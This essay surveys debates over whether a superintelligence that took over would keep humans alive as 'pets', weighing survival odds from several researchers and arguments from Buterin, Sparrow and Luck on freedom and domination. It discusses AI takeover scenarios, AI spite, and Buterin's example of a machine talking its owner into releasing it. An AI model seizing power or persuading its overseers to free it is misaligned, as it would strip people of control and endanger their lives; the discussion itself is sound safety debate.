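A superintelligence that liked something about humans might still not keep them as they are. Over thousands of years, people who wanted animal companions bred some wolves into dogs, which are friendlier and easier to live with, and people shot and poisoned the remaining wolves across much of Europe and North America. Dogs benefited, but it would be odd to say that humans had kept wolves as pets. A superintelligence could change humans much faster, and might continue until they were no longer recognisably human.

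A superintelligence might not need living humans. Soares says that an AI would have to enjoy having humans around more than "whatever plethora of puppets" it could make from their atoms. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote a speech for a future machine called GPT-100, which says that simulated humans would serve its research far better than Earth would. It plans to reset them to 1999, which it considers the peak of humanity. Another commenter imagined an AI that valued one kind of activity in the human brain and filled the universe with chips that imitated only that activity.

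In all these examples, the AI likes some feature of humans and can get more of it elsewhere. Christiano argues that people have a different attitude toward cows, because they care a little about actual cows getting what they want. If they only enjoyed how cows look, better-looking cows would satisfy them. An AI that cared about actual humans in the same way would have no use for a substitute. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* described a similar AI that respects the boundaries of whatever creatures already exist. It would never create humans, but it would leave the existing ones alone.

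Someone choosing a puppy may want a particular breed, coat and temperament, but few owners would later swap their old dog for a better one. The comparison with pets is reassuring only if a superintelligence would feel about existing people the way an owner feels about that old dog, and nothing about pet-keeping makes this likely.

### Care that makes survival worse

An AI might also keep people alive for reasons they would hate. One participant in Christiano's second exchange with Soares asked why an AI that could pick up a trillionth part of kindness by accident would not also pick up a trillionth part of enjoying its enemies' suffering, or of enjoying power over others. The participant thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, being killed might be preferable to what such a mixture of motives produced. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who offer an AI's slight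 care for humans as a comfort rarely mention *s-risks*, the term researchers use for outcomes involving suffering on an enormous scale.

Christiano replied that he disputed only the claim that AIs would care too little either way to bother keeping humans. He thought spite was much less likely in AIs than in humans, because it would rarely help a model during training. The critic suggested that developers might produce spite by training AIs to compete with one another, or by trying to teach them a sense of justice. Both replies are guesses, but the possibility of spite does make Christiano's argument less reassuring, because evidence that an AI's preferences will be messy is evidence for nastier motives as well as kindness.

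### How likely survival is

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely reason for humanity to die was a fight between powerful AIs, because a delay of a few days that hardly mattered to AIs as a whole could make one of them lose a war. He thought AIs were less likely to kill people out of pure indifference.

Greenblatt reached similar numbers by adding up separate causes, again assuming that AIs have already taken over against their developers' intentions. He thought there was perhaps an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from their own preferences or deals with others, and an 80 percent chance that a small motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives,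 deliberate killing and deaths during the takeover, he estimated a 25 percent chance of extinction and expected about half of all people to die. His count of deaths includes some people who are still alive, such as anyone whom an AI has rewired to approve of it.

A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader put the chance of care coming from the AI's own training at only 1 percent, reasoning that developers skilled enough to instil it would probably have prevented the takeover. Soares is more pessimistic, and said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI would kill everyone if people build it with anything like today's methods and understanding. These views mostly reflect how each person judges the same few arguments, and Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative.

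Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers deliberately give AIs something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only good example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Such an instinct would also deal with the problem of substitutes, because a mother is attached to her own child. Hinton said he did not know how to build it into an AI.

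## Whether life as a pet would be worth wanting

Wozniak liked the idea of a superintelligence that cares about humans and keeps them safe, healthy and entertained. Musk didn't like it, but neither man said much about what would make such a life good or bad. Buterin and the philosophers Sparrow and Morgan Luck have tried to explain what would.

### The best future anyone could name

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares much of the enthusiasm but makes an exception for AI, which he thinks could overtake humans as the dominant species and possibly wipe them out. He then asks whether people would like the resulting world even if they survived.

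To find out, he asked for any depiction, fictional or not, of a future with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where humans live alongside superintelligent AIs called Minds. Medicine could keep the humans alive indefinitely, though most choose to die after about 400 years. They are comfortable and have plenty to do.

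Buterin objects that the Minds run everything. Even when a human in the novels seems to be doing something important, a Mind is usually behind it and could have managed without the human. People can set themselves challenges, but these are rather artificial. A climber, for example, can order the local Mind not to catch them if they fall. Buterin asked ChatGPT why the Minds give humans jobs and found the answers underwhelming. He concluded that in a friendly world run by superintelligent AIs, it is very hard for humans to be "anything other than pets".

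Novels are weak evidence for this, since Banks chose how his Minds behave. But when Buterin asked for the most attractive future people could imagine, the most popular answer, Banks's Culture, still had this flaw.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly defined being pets as a state in which individuals might have great freedom in their private lives, but human agency would no longer affect the course of civilisation. Most people today have almost no effect on that course either, and they don't feel like pets. Humanity would lose its collective influence, along with the chance for a few ambitious people to do something that matters. According to a passage in Buterin's essay, only a small number of people have such a strong need to be needed that they would give up comfort for it.

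Rob Wiblin pressed Buterin on this in a 2024 interview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had enjoyed being a child, even though he didn't understand what the adults were doing, and could imagine enjoying something similar again. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and pointed to people with tens of millions of dollars who keep working. Wiblin thought such people were overrepresented in the news, and that many others were happy with a quiet family life. Buterin said he would like to know more about what people want, but wondered how they would feel if they knew they could never have an impact again.

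The rich are an unrepresentative sample, because people who become that rich are unusually likely to enjoy working. Buterin's last point is better. Someone who happily chooses a quiet life may feel differently about having no alternative.

### Why humans would not stay in command

The obvious alternative is for humans to give the orders, as they do in *Star Trek*. Buterin thinks this would be very unstable. He suspects that the show's starships are about a decade away from being entirely computer-controlled, and would then not need large hallways, artificial gravity or climate control.

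One reason is competition. A human commander would be much less intelligent than the machine and have less information, so civilisations that let their machines decide would outperform those that didn't. The other reason is that the machines might talk their way free. Buterin asks you to imagine that you are legally the slave of an eight-year-old child. If you could talk to the child for long enough, you could probably get them to sign a piece of paper releasing you. (He admits that he has not run the experiment.)

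The example assumes that the slave wants to be free. A machine that wanted only to carry out its owner's wishes would have no reason to ask for the signature. Competition is a more general threat because even the owners of obedient machines would keep handing decisions over to them to keep up with everyone else.

Some people hope to avoid a single all-powerful AI by having many companies build AIs of similar strength. Buterin has tried to maintain this kind of balance in Ethereum, where deliberate effort cut the share of the network running the most popular software from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. He doubts that anyone could restore the balance among AIs more powerful than humans. Even if the balance lasted, humans would still be pets, with several owners instead of one. He therefore calls the pets scenario an "attractor", meaning an outcome that many paths lead to and few lead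 out of.

### Merging with the machines

Buterin's preferred way to avoid life as pets is for humans to become part of the superintelligence. The process would start with tools that let a person and an AI work together throughout a task, such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain–computer interfaces would come next, cutting the delay in communication between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and eventually mind uploading. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work, because the interfaces would read and write people's thoughts. He also thinks AIs would be less likely to act against human values if humans took part in each step of their decisions.

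The first of Wiblin's two objections was that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before brain implants were good enough. Buterin said in the same interview that AI progress over the previous year had been slower than many people expected. That impression now looks mistaken, so the objection is stronger than when Wiblin made it.

Wiblin's second objection was that someone who wants to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a plane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Similarly, the competition that pushes people to adopt AI would push them to remove the human from the combination.

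Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence in the real world involves politics, deception and other social skills that humans evolved to be good at. He added that developers already build the plane around a bird, because they train AIs on terabytes of text and video made by humans. But this only shows that humans are useful for making an AI, which may have no further use for them once it has learned from that material.

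If competition removes *Star Trek*'s human captains because they are slow, it should also remove the slow human parts of the merged minds in Buterin's solution. He partly concedes this. In the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, uploaded people copy themselves until there is no slack left for leisure, and Buterin worries that such a world might eventually favour minds that weren't conscious. He said his first instinct there might be to leave on a spacecraft at 99 percent of the speed of light.

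Merging with AI would be more promising if something held back the AIs that had no human part. Buterin is wary of giving any authority that much power, because he fears a permanent totalitarian government. But he polled people on whether they would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or see it delayed ten years for everyone. The samples were small, but a majority chose delay in all nine polls.

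His follow-up essay, "d/acc: one year later", went further in this direction. It proposed legal liability for those who build, supply and use AI, and a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware, according to the news site Coinlive. A pause could give implants time to catch up, but it would require some of the central enforcement that he distrusts.

Buterin has not given up on merging with AI. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reported in 2025 that he wanted AI tools whose output people could edit as they went, and a brain interface that sensed their reactions. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's AI agent meant to earn money, improve itself and copy itself without human help. According to ForkLog, he warned that such projects raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" as AI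 grows more powerful. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which protects people without taking away their freedom. These remarks are consistent with his 2023 essay, but they don't answer Wiblin's point about the bird.

### Why a kind owner is still a master

Buterin would object to the pets scenario even if the machines never interfered with anyone, because humans would have no important part to play. Sparrow's complaint is that humans would not be free, which would still be true if the machines gave everyone an important job.

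He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of *republicanism*, a tradition unrelated to the American party. Republicans think you are free only if nobody has the power to stop you at will from doing what you want. Anyone with that power *dominates* you, even if they never use it. This is a stricter standard than the view many people hold, that you are free as long as nobody actually stops you.

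According to Pettit, one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the other's interests, as the other understands them. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

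A pet that is free to roam the house is in the same position. Its owner may be devoted to it, but it can run and play only because the owner allows it. Sparrow compares a friendly superintelligence to a benevolent dictator, who still has a dictator's power over people.

Governments also interfere in people's lives, but republicans don't think all of them dominate their citizens. A good government has to justify its decisions in public, and citizens who aren't convinced can stop it, if necessary by overthrowing it. Sparrow considers an AI that asks humans what they want and carries it out, much as a civil service does for elected politicians. Such an AI would listen, but nobody could stop it if it ceased to listen, because a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power.

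Sparrow also considers an AI that would certainly never want to harm humans. He thinks it would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Humans would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and he isn't sure it would count as a genuine agent. Fixing its goals would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests were slightly wrong.

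Sparrow's last test is Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer. Humans could not do this with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Sparrow expects many women and employees to recognise this from their own lives.

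Sparrow therefore thinks that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He accepts that humans might sometimes be right to agree to become pets, but says they should see this as a "threat rather than promise".

Sparrow's argument is convincing for a superintelligence that might change its mind, but much less so for one that certainly won't, and he admits that this second case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. The flattery and the ruined plans come from uncertainty about what the master will do. Without that uncertainty, only inferior status remains, which some people would mind a great deal and others hardly at all. Sparrow also says that the benefits of AI would have to be "spectacular indeed" to be worth the loss of freedom, but he doesn't weigh them, and an end to most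 disease might be spectacular enough.

### Whether the same argument counts against God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that if Sparrow's reasoning shows we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, it also shows we shouldn't want God to exist. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and no human could prevent it or remove God from power. God would therefore fail the eyeball test even more clearly than a superintelligence would. Luck expects many people to find this conclusion about God hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could.

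Sparrow could accept it, as some atheists would. He might prefer to say that God is good by definition, whereas an AI's goodness depends on whether its developers did their job properly. This difference is important, but Sparrow can't easily use it, because he says a master's motives don't affect whether the master dominates you.

Luck then questions whether people should want to be completely free, and describes two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humans invent technologies that make them decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, the humans decide to attack any alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, a superintelligence. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them.

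The second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates humans in it. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom instead of maximal freedom. An ideal master would leave people as free as possible but keep the power to intervene when it should. Sometimes intervening would be wrong even if it prevented harm. Luck thinks nobody should step in when a parent scolds a child slightly too harshly, but somebody should when a parent burns a child with a cigarette.

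The example shows that domination can be good for someone, but in this case it benefits the aliens. We learn little from it about whether life under such a master would be good for the humans. The example also depends on humanity agreeing to do something monstrous. Ordinarily, people can stop wrongdoers with police and courts that they control, and Pettit would not count that as domination.

Luck's other comparison is with parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't raise children without some power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Children would lose good care and intimacy if that power were removed, so parents should dominate them only as much as they need to. Luck uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults resemble children.

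But parents answer to courts and social services, and they lose their power over their children as the children grow up. A pet's owner never expects it to become independent. The comparison with parents and Wiblin's happy memories of childhood would both be more reassuring if the superintelligence were trying to raise humans to be its equals.

Luck's reply shows that being dominated isn't always a decisive objection, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would be a suitable master. Luck is not particularly confident that one would be.

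### Better than being dead

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave a blunter reply in *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet*. The commenter argues that if people can make an AI care enough to keep humans as pets but don't know how to make it care more, "It's better to be a happy pet than to be dead."

The commenter doubts that people have a strong innate objection to being pets. Evolution never had a chance to make people dislike being pets of AIs, and following a powerful leader was often a better strategy than rebelling. Most people also grew up in the care of parents who had power over them. Many people already depend on others to stay alive, and their lives are still valuable.

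This seems right, and Sparrow could agree with it, because the commenter is comparing two outcomes while Sparrow is asking whether to build the machine. Luck uses an aeroplane to show why the value of the best outcome matters to that decision. People board planes although they might crash, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best that could happen were that hijackers took the plane and released everyone unharmed after a traumatic few days, you could decide to stay at home without knowing the odds of a crash.

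The same point can be put as a formula. Let life without superintelligence have a value of 0, life as pets a value of *b*, and extinction a value of −*d*. If *p* is the chance that humans end up as pets rather than extinct, building the machine is better on average only if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *d*

The commenter claims that *b* is greater than −*d*, and Sparrow claims that *b* is below zero. Both can be true, and if they are, no value of *p* makes building the machine worthwhile. If Wozniak is right and *b* is positive, the odds of survival matter. For example, if extinction is nine times as bad as life as a pet is good, *p* has to be above 90 percent for building the machine to be worthwhile.

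The commenter thinks the decision about a treaty to stop superintelligence should depend on which course is more likely to get people killed, not on how they feel about being pets. Going by the formula, both matter. But it leaves out better outcomes, such as Buterin's merger, and assumes that life without superintelligence is available. Luck adds a similar condition, that the alternatives to flying aren't worse. Buterin expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually unless a world government prevents it. If he is right and no such government appears, nobody can choose life without superintelligence, and the relevant question becomes whether a happy pet is better off than a dead human.
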